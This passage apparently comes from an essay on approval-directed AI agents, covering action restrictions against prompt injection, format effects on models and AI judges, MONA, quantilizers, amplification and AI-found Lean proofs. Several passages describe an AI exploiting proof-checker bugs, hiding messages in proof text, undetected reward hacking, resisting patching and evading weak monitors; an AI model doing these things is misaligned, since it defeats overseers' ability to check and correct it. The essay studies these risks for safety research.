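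*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows some free text but limits its length. An "explore agent" reads everything and sends short hints to a "safe agent", which takes the actions. The explore agent can see what the safe agent has done so far, so it only needs to pass on what is missing for the next step. The system cuts off or blocks any hint that is too long, and a detector looks for hidden instructions in the rest. The design kept agents useful on software and office tasks and prevented the attacks it was tested against.

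Twin Agent relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long. This is a much weaker basis than checking every possible input. A hint of 22 lowercase letters has more than $10^{30}$ possible values, so nobody can rule out a short attack by testing them all. The length limit may need to shrink if attackers find shorter attacks.

Designers can sometimes remove free text from actions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether one model could rescue another's failed task by replacing a single action. To keep the first model from passing along a whole plan, their system deleted free-text fields such as "reason" and "summary", shortened other text, and never repeated free text in a tool's output. The best model's replacements still raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over replaying the original action. The paper used these rules to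 make the measurement fair rather than for safety, but it shows that an action can be very useful without room for an explanation.

### How formats change answers and ratings

Asking a model to answer in a structured format can make its answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten language models to answer in a data format (JSON or XML) or a document format (Markdown or LaTeX) instead of ordinary prose. On three reasoning tests, the six models with downloadable weights lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average, even when nothing forced them to follow the format. Three newer closed models lost nothing on average.

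Developers can also enforce a format by blocking every word or symbol that would break it. Lee and colleagues found that asking for the format lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model that lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the system enforced XML. Most of the loss disappeared when models answered freely first and then put the answer into the required format.

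*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for a third. The models' separate reasoning was switched off, so they may have had to do their arithmetic within the JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement does no harm under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must stay the same, and the correct answer must be among those the format allows. If $P(Y^*)$ is the probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ without enforcement, the probability with enforcement is

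$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad 0 < Z^* \le 1$$

Here $Z^*$ is the product of the total probabilities that the model assigns to permitted symbols at each step of writing the correct answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct one-word answer and 0.2 to words that the format forbids. Blocking those words raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the format forbids the correct answer, the chance falls to zero.

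In their experiments, ruling out invalid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. Restricting the reasoning helped only when the required way of reasoning was a good one. These results suggest letting Arthur think in free text and restricting only what it sends. But Hugh shouldn't take a correctly completed form as a sign of a good decision. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models in particular may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

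Formats affect evaluators too, which matters if Hugh relies on AI assistants to rate actions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the same model gives systematically different verdicts when it answers on a scale from 1 to 5 than when it answers "true" or "false". The researchers traced the difference to the models' internals, where a shared part forms the judgement and separate, more fragile parts turn it into a number or a word. They could read the judgement directly from the shared part, whatever format the prompt specified.

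No format is best in every case. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge other models' tool calls, a form with a separate rating for each criterion beat free-form judging by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pair of models. For another pair, the form was better by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but worse by 0.8 on hard ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about how the rating scale affects reliability.

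A format is worrying for an approval-directed agent when it changes the order of the ratings. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found such reversals in a related setting. It compared three small models using multiple-choice, scaled and open-ended questions, and changing the format often reversed which model looked more biased. Hugh could have his assistants rate Arthur's leading proposals in two formats and look at the proposals himself whenever the two formats produce different winners.

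## What capability the restrictions give up

Christiano points out that whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, for example, an approval-directed player makes the moves that Hugh would think are good rather than the moves that are actually good. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, it can't use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans. Christiano considers this a serious problem but thinks developers can fix it by trial and error, because the agent underperforms instead of failing in surprising ways.

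The limit depends on how well Hugh can judge actions, not on how well he can think of them. He may be unable to finish a crossword but still see at once that someone else's solution is right. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so Hugh might approve every line of a long calculation without understanding why the answer comes out as it does. Similarly, Christiano expects that an agent built from many approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and counts this as an advantage.

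Hugh can sometimes get around the limit by approving a method instead of individual actions. For example, he can approve "play whatever the chess program recommends" without understanding why it recommends sacrificing its queen, because he knows that the program beats every human and he can easily verify a checkmate. Most of Arthur's work produces no result that is as easy to verify.

### Good actions that Hugh would not have taken himself

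Hugh could come to approve an unfamiliar action in different ways. He may recognise it as good as soon as he sees it, as with a clause that settles a contract dispute he had given up on. He may check it with a tool, as with a proof that a computer can verify but he can't follow. Or he may see that it works, though nobody can say why, as with a delivery schedule that has dozens of odd adjustments and reliably saves money. Each restriction rules out a different mix of these actions.

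| Restriction | Hugh recognises it as good | A tool can check it | It works, but nobody can say why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Lost unless somebody adds it to the list | Lost unless the list allows anything that passes the check | Lost, except as a choice among listed options |
| Rejecting what Hugh doesn't understand | Kept | Kept if Hugh accepts the tool's verdict as a reason | Lost |
| Human-like actions only | Lost if people would almost never do it | Lost if people would almost never do it | Kept if people already do it |
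| Approving each step in advance | Kept if Hugh can see what each step is for | Kept if the check can run first | Lost |
| Showing each evaluator a small piece | Lost if nobody can judge it in pieces | Kept if the tool gives a short verdict | Mostly lost |

An oracle limited to a fixed list of answers can still use some knowledge that nobody can explain. The owners of Armstrong and O'Rorke's share-picking oracle don't need to know how it chose a company, because they can later check the choice against the market.

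An agent that copies people can also use knowledge that they have but can't explain. If it imitates a fluent translator, for example, it can pick up phrasing that the translator could never justify. But it gives up inventions of its own that Hugh would have approved. If designers also apply the rule about understanding, Arthur loses the translator's intuition too, and can take only actions that a person might have taken and could have explained.

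### Move 37 and the particle accelerator

In the second game of its match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to get from an agent trained with MONA, because a human overseer could not have predicted how much it would help. An overseer who rated the move after the game would have approved of it, but MONA forbids ratings that depend on outcomes.

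Limiting AlphaGo to human-like moves would also have made it unlikely to play the move. If a model of strong human players gives the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of human-like moves would play it at most 1% of the time, even if it had the highest rating. To play it every time, the quantilizer would have to pick from the top 0.01%. At that setting, its guarantee would allow a harmful move to become 10,000 times as likely as it is among humans.

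The loss is easy to regret in Go because winning is perfectly defined. When a reward may be faulty, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery humans had missed or a bad strategy in an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that people can't be relied on to notice when they face this ambiguity, let alone resolve it.

In Christiano's particle accelerator example, Hugh must decide whether to approve a design whose physics he can't follow. If he approves it, he is trusting that whatever he measures afterwards will reveal any problem. If he refuses, he also has to refuse every other design he can't follow, which Christiano says would permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do.

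How sure Hugh should be before approving depends on the stakes. If a good design is worth $G$ and a bad one costs $L$, approving is worthwhile on average when the probability that the design is good exceeds

$$\frac{L}{G + L}$$

A bad move in a game of Go loses about as much as a good one gains, so Hugh can approve a move if he thinks the probability that it's good is a little over 50%. If a bad accelerator would do 100 times as much harm as a good one would do good, he needs to be more than 99% sure the accelerator is good before approving it, and he is unlikely to be that sure of an argument he can't follow.

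Christiano worries about lost capability mainly because of competition. If safe AI is less effective than the alternative, he expects competition to push developers towards whatever is most effective. To prevent this, developers would have to agree to hold back, or researchers would have to find methods that are both safe and effective. He guesses that without competition, the problem of building AI that does what people want might be about a third as large. On this view, a restriction that makes Arthur much less useful may not protect anyone, because few developers will adopt it.

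### Proofs that people can check but not follow

In mathematics, people now accept some work they don't understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had understood almost none of the proofs. But the Unique Games proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step.

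Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years. Her first impression was that nobody could read the paper without help from an AI. The paper cited earlier work without saying why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and it relied on a strange new code with a recursive construction. When she asked the model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

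When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take more than two years of full-time work. An overseer who rejected everything she didn't understand would have rejected this proof. Because Lean checks the proof, she needs to understand only the theorem and whether its formal statement matches it, which is much less work than following the argument.

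The checker also affects reliability. Aaronson's post on that proof, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that mathematicians had so far had to retract several AI results without Lean certificates but none with them. Many of the results OpenAI released in October have no certificate yet. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results in theoretical computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal version could have problems. An overseer who accepts only certified proofs therefore gives up some correct ones, at least until somebody formalises them.

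A search could fool even a proof checker acting as the overseer. Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove a false statement. He sees no sign that this is happening, but he wants the flaws fixed urgently. They are much easier to fix than flaws in Hugh's judgement, because a proof checker is a program with precise rules.

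Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is worth proving or that the file contains nothing besides the proof. If Arthur could choose freely between two forms of each line, a proof of 17.4 million lines could hide about two megabytes of messages.

No proof checker like Lean exists for the accelerator. Engineers can simulate the beam and check the strength of the magnets, but nobody can formally state everything that would make the machine a good idea. The same is true of most letters, business plans and negotiations. Checkers let Hugh recover a great deal of lost capability in mathematics and some in programming, where he can state exactly what he wants.

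### Whether a stronger overseer recovers the loss

Dai expected amplification to eventually restore the capability lost when an overseer rejects actions it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that the overseer might not understand a good action until the agent had become much more capable. By then, he argued, there would be subtler good actions that only an even more sophisticated agent could explain.

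As an invented example, suppose that Hugh can follow actions up to a difficulty of 10, that Arthur can find good ones up to 15, and that each round of amplification and training doubles both limits. After one round, Hugh can follow actions up to 20, which covers everything Arthur could find before, but Arthur can now find actions up to 30. The restriction therefore never rules out an action permanently, but it always delays the hardest ones by one round.

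The outcome is worse if Arthur's limit triples each round while Hugh's doubles, because the delay grows. Actions that Arthur finds at the start become available one round later. The hardest actions it can find after the first round take two more rounds to become available, and the hardest it can find after the third round take three more. A developer who lets its agent act without approval could use all of these actions as soon as the agent finds them.

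Christiano hopes to keep the gap between agent and overseer small through amplification, which he compares to having a team of 20 people oversee one person who is very slightly smarter than they are. The team members are only one training update behind, so by dividing the work they may be able to judge the smarter person's decisions better than that person can. He considers it an open question whether this works. If it does, the overseer knows everything the agent knows, and restricting the agent to actions the overseer can understand gives up little capability.

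The recent proofs offer evidence on both sides. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, said that he didn't yet understand the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it and understood it.

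Four of those experts had already written a guide to the proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the proof around four main steps and connects each to earlier mathematics. A non-public Anthropic model had helped to find the proof, and the experts used Anthropic's public models while working to understand and explain it. This looks like successful amplification, since people with publicly available assistants came to understand a proof that a model they couldn't use themselves had helped to find.

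However, they were explaining a proof that Lean could confirm, whereas an overseer checking a plan for hidden flaws can't start by assuming that the plan works. The guide's version of the theorem also has weaker exponents than the original. Blanc and colleagues chose not to optimise the exponents in order to make the main ideas stand out, so the guide doesn't show that a clear proof of the stronger result is impossible.

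The Riemann proof is closer to what Christiano feared. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, and he wonders how many more such results will arrive in the meantime. Mathematicians can use the theorem while they do this work, because Lean can check the proof. An overseer without a checker would have to either wait years for each good action or approve actions she doesn't understand.

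Dai asked why developers couldn't avoid the problem by training the agent to imitate its amplified overseer. People usually choose reinforcement learning when they have no demonstrations, find ratings easier to collect, or want to exceed the demonstrator. To Dai, none of these reasons seemed to apply if the overseer could already perform at the desired level. Christiano didn't see how an agent could compete without reinforcement learning unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Another participant suggested that, with limited computing power, finding an action the overseer approves of may be much easier than copying the overseer.

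A stronger overseer is also slower and more expensive. Christiano calculates that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, she must rate fewer than one in ten of its actions, or oversight will cost more than the agent. He thought that even a tenfold slowdown might be a smaller handicap than doing without reinforcement learning. Dai suspected that an agent that has to predict a complicated overseer might test fewer candidates in the same time than one with a simple reward, and might have less capacity left for searching well.

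### Restricting the search or repairing the overseer

Christiano and Dai disagreed about whether restricting the agent's search is the right remedy. Christiano thought keeping an agent close to a human-like policy, or training the agent and the human to act more like each other, was tricky but might help. His larger concern was that developers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to make decisions, and he thought an agent must be able to do this while in use to compete. Amplification also involves search, because it multiplies the searching each person in the group does. If Hugh's ratings become unreliable under such a search, limiting Arthur's training does not solve the problem.

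Dai replied that some searches are more dangerous than others. Reinforcement learning searches blindly, and designers have to set its safety limits in advance for every situation. An overseer, or a model trained to act like one, can tailor a search to one decision, using greater knowledge of that decision to choose how many candidates to test and to avoid generating the kinds that might trigger a flaw in the ratings.

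Say Hugh wants a shorter proof of a theorem and a reply to an angry customer. Lean will reject any invalid proof, so he can let Arthur try a million. For the reply, where clever wording could mislead him, he might compare five drafts that a person could have written. A single limit for both tasks will either restrict the proof search too much or allow unnecessary risks with the reply.

Dai's argument is convincing for weaknesses the overseer knows about. Someone easily swayed by flattery can decline to compare a thousand compliments even if they haven't learned to resist them, so restricting a search can be much easier than correcting poor judgement. But restricting the search does little about weaknesses nobody has discovered, and a large search is good at finding those. It also doesn't remove the blind search during training, which shapes Arthur before Hugh asks it for anything.

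Christiano hoped to make the repairs mainly through security amplification, which splits questions into pieces too small to carry an attack. Dai had already taken this into account and worried that the splitting itself introduces flaws, since breaking down a task is like programming and people make mistakes in it. Christiano had also written that the method removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. The learning process may add others, and a trained model may be unable to represent a fully secure way of acting. If repairs will always be incomplete, developers have a reason to restrict the search as well, at least for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

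### Measured costs

Few experiments measure what an approval-directed agent loses when its designers shrink its set of candidate actions. The closest comparisons come from systems that choose actions by predicted results instead of an overseer's ratings. *Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SHIFT, in which a small language model designs a team of AI agents to answer each question. At each step, the model can add an agent, give an agent an instruction, or let an agent use a tool. SHIFT explores many possible designs, predicts how well each would do, and runs only the chosen one.

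One experiment limited which kinds of step SHIFT could take on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which tests whether a system can combine facts from different documents. With every kind of step available, SHIFT answered 69.4% correctly. Its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, to 67.9%, when it could only hand out tools, and by 9.1 points, to 60.3%, when it could only add instructions.

Part of the larger loss may come from bad choices among the remaining steps. The same underlying model scored 67.9% on the full HotpotQA test when it answered each question directly. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but adding instructions seems to have done more harm than good. The team imposed these limits only after training, and a system trained under them might have learned to use its few options better.

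Restrictions also appear to give up little capability on HotpotQA, because one agent without tools can do nearly as well as any team. The gap between a single direct answer and SHIFT's full search is much larger on other tasks.

| Task | Direct answer | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Questions about office documents (OfficeQA) | 8.9% | 59.3% |
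| General assistance (GAIA) | 4.6% | 68.6% |

A designer who tested a restriction only on school mathematics would conclude that it barely reduced the agent's performance, even though it would make the agent nearly useless as a general assistant. These differences in performance combine the effects of tools, instructions and extra agents, so they give a rough upper limit on how much removing any one of them would reduce performance. The full search also used about 84 times as much text as direct answers, averaged over the study's six tasks.

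One version of SHIFT is more relevant to approval because the model always took the single step that led to the design with the highest predicted value. It averaged 60.2% over the six tasks, compared with 79.9% for the full search. Adding an agent may help only after later steps give it tools and instructions, and a prediction of the current design's value doesn't count that later benefit.

A third version scored 79.8% while still taking one step at a time, so that wasn't the problem in itself. It was trained to reproduce the choices of the full search, and it always took the step that the model rated highest. For an approval-directed agent, this suggests that approving single steps can give up very little capability if each rating reflects how useful the step will be later. SHIFT learned to predict that usefulness from searches that relied on measured results, but MONA's overseer would have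 to use her own judgement, and her predictions may be much worse.

The same paper provides data for estimating how much accuracy an agent loses by choosing at random among the best actions. On 400 HotpotQA questions, Sagar and colleagues had a weaker model carry out different designs from the same set of candidates. The design with the highest predicted value answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, the second highest 37.7%, and one picked at random 39.1%. A quantilizer that chose randomly between the top two would therefore average about 43.7%, keeping 4.6 points of the top design's 10.5-point advantage over a random pick.

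On 200 school mathematics questions, the same calculation gives 91.3% for the quantilizer, 92.6% for always choosing the best design and 89.7% for picking at random. The quantilizer again loses about half of the benefit of choosing the best design. The predictions came from a model trained on measured results and were evidently good at identifying the best design, so the randomness reduced accuracy without improving safety. If an approval model greatly overrated some candidates, the quantilizer could easily do better than always choosing the top-rated one.

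### When the loss is worth accepting

Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises that reward. But when the measure is faulty, the agent with the lower score may do better work, as the MONA agent did in their test-writing experiment. In their view, developers choose a balance between an agent's capacity to excel in novel ways and the strength of the evidence that its actions will turn out well.

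The team that developed MONA advised in 2025 against using it for the agents of the time, except in special cases. Those agents were fairly weak and people used them where little was at stake, so an incomprehensible strategy could do only limited harm. Developers could usually notice a reward hack and change the reward before it caused a catastrophe. The team developed MONA early so that researchers would understand its drawbacks before anyone needed it.

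They expect this advice to change when important reward hacks go undetected or when developers can't correct them, especially if models can copy themselves. An agent might be running in too many places to patch, or it might resist being patched. MONA may then be necessary, though they don't think it would be sufficient.

The usual alternative, monitoring an agent and penalising whatever the monitor catches, can become less effective with use. Training against a weak monitor favours misbehaviour that the monitor misses, which Farquhar and colleagues compare to a weak antibiotic killing the vulnerable bacteria and leaving the resistant ones to multiply.

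Agents have become much more capable since 2025. In mathematics, experts can no longer quickly follow the strongest systems' best work, which was one of the conditions that made MONA attractive. Mathematicians have a reliable checker, and a false theorem rarely hurts anyone, but the overseer of an agent that runs a company's finances has neither protection.
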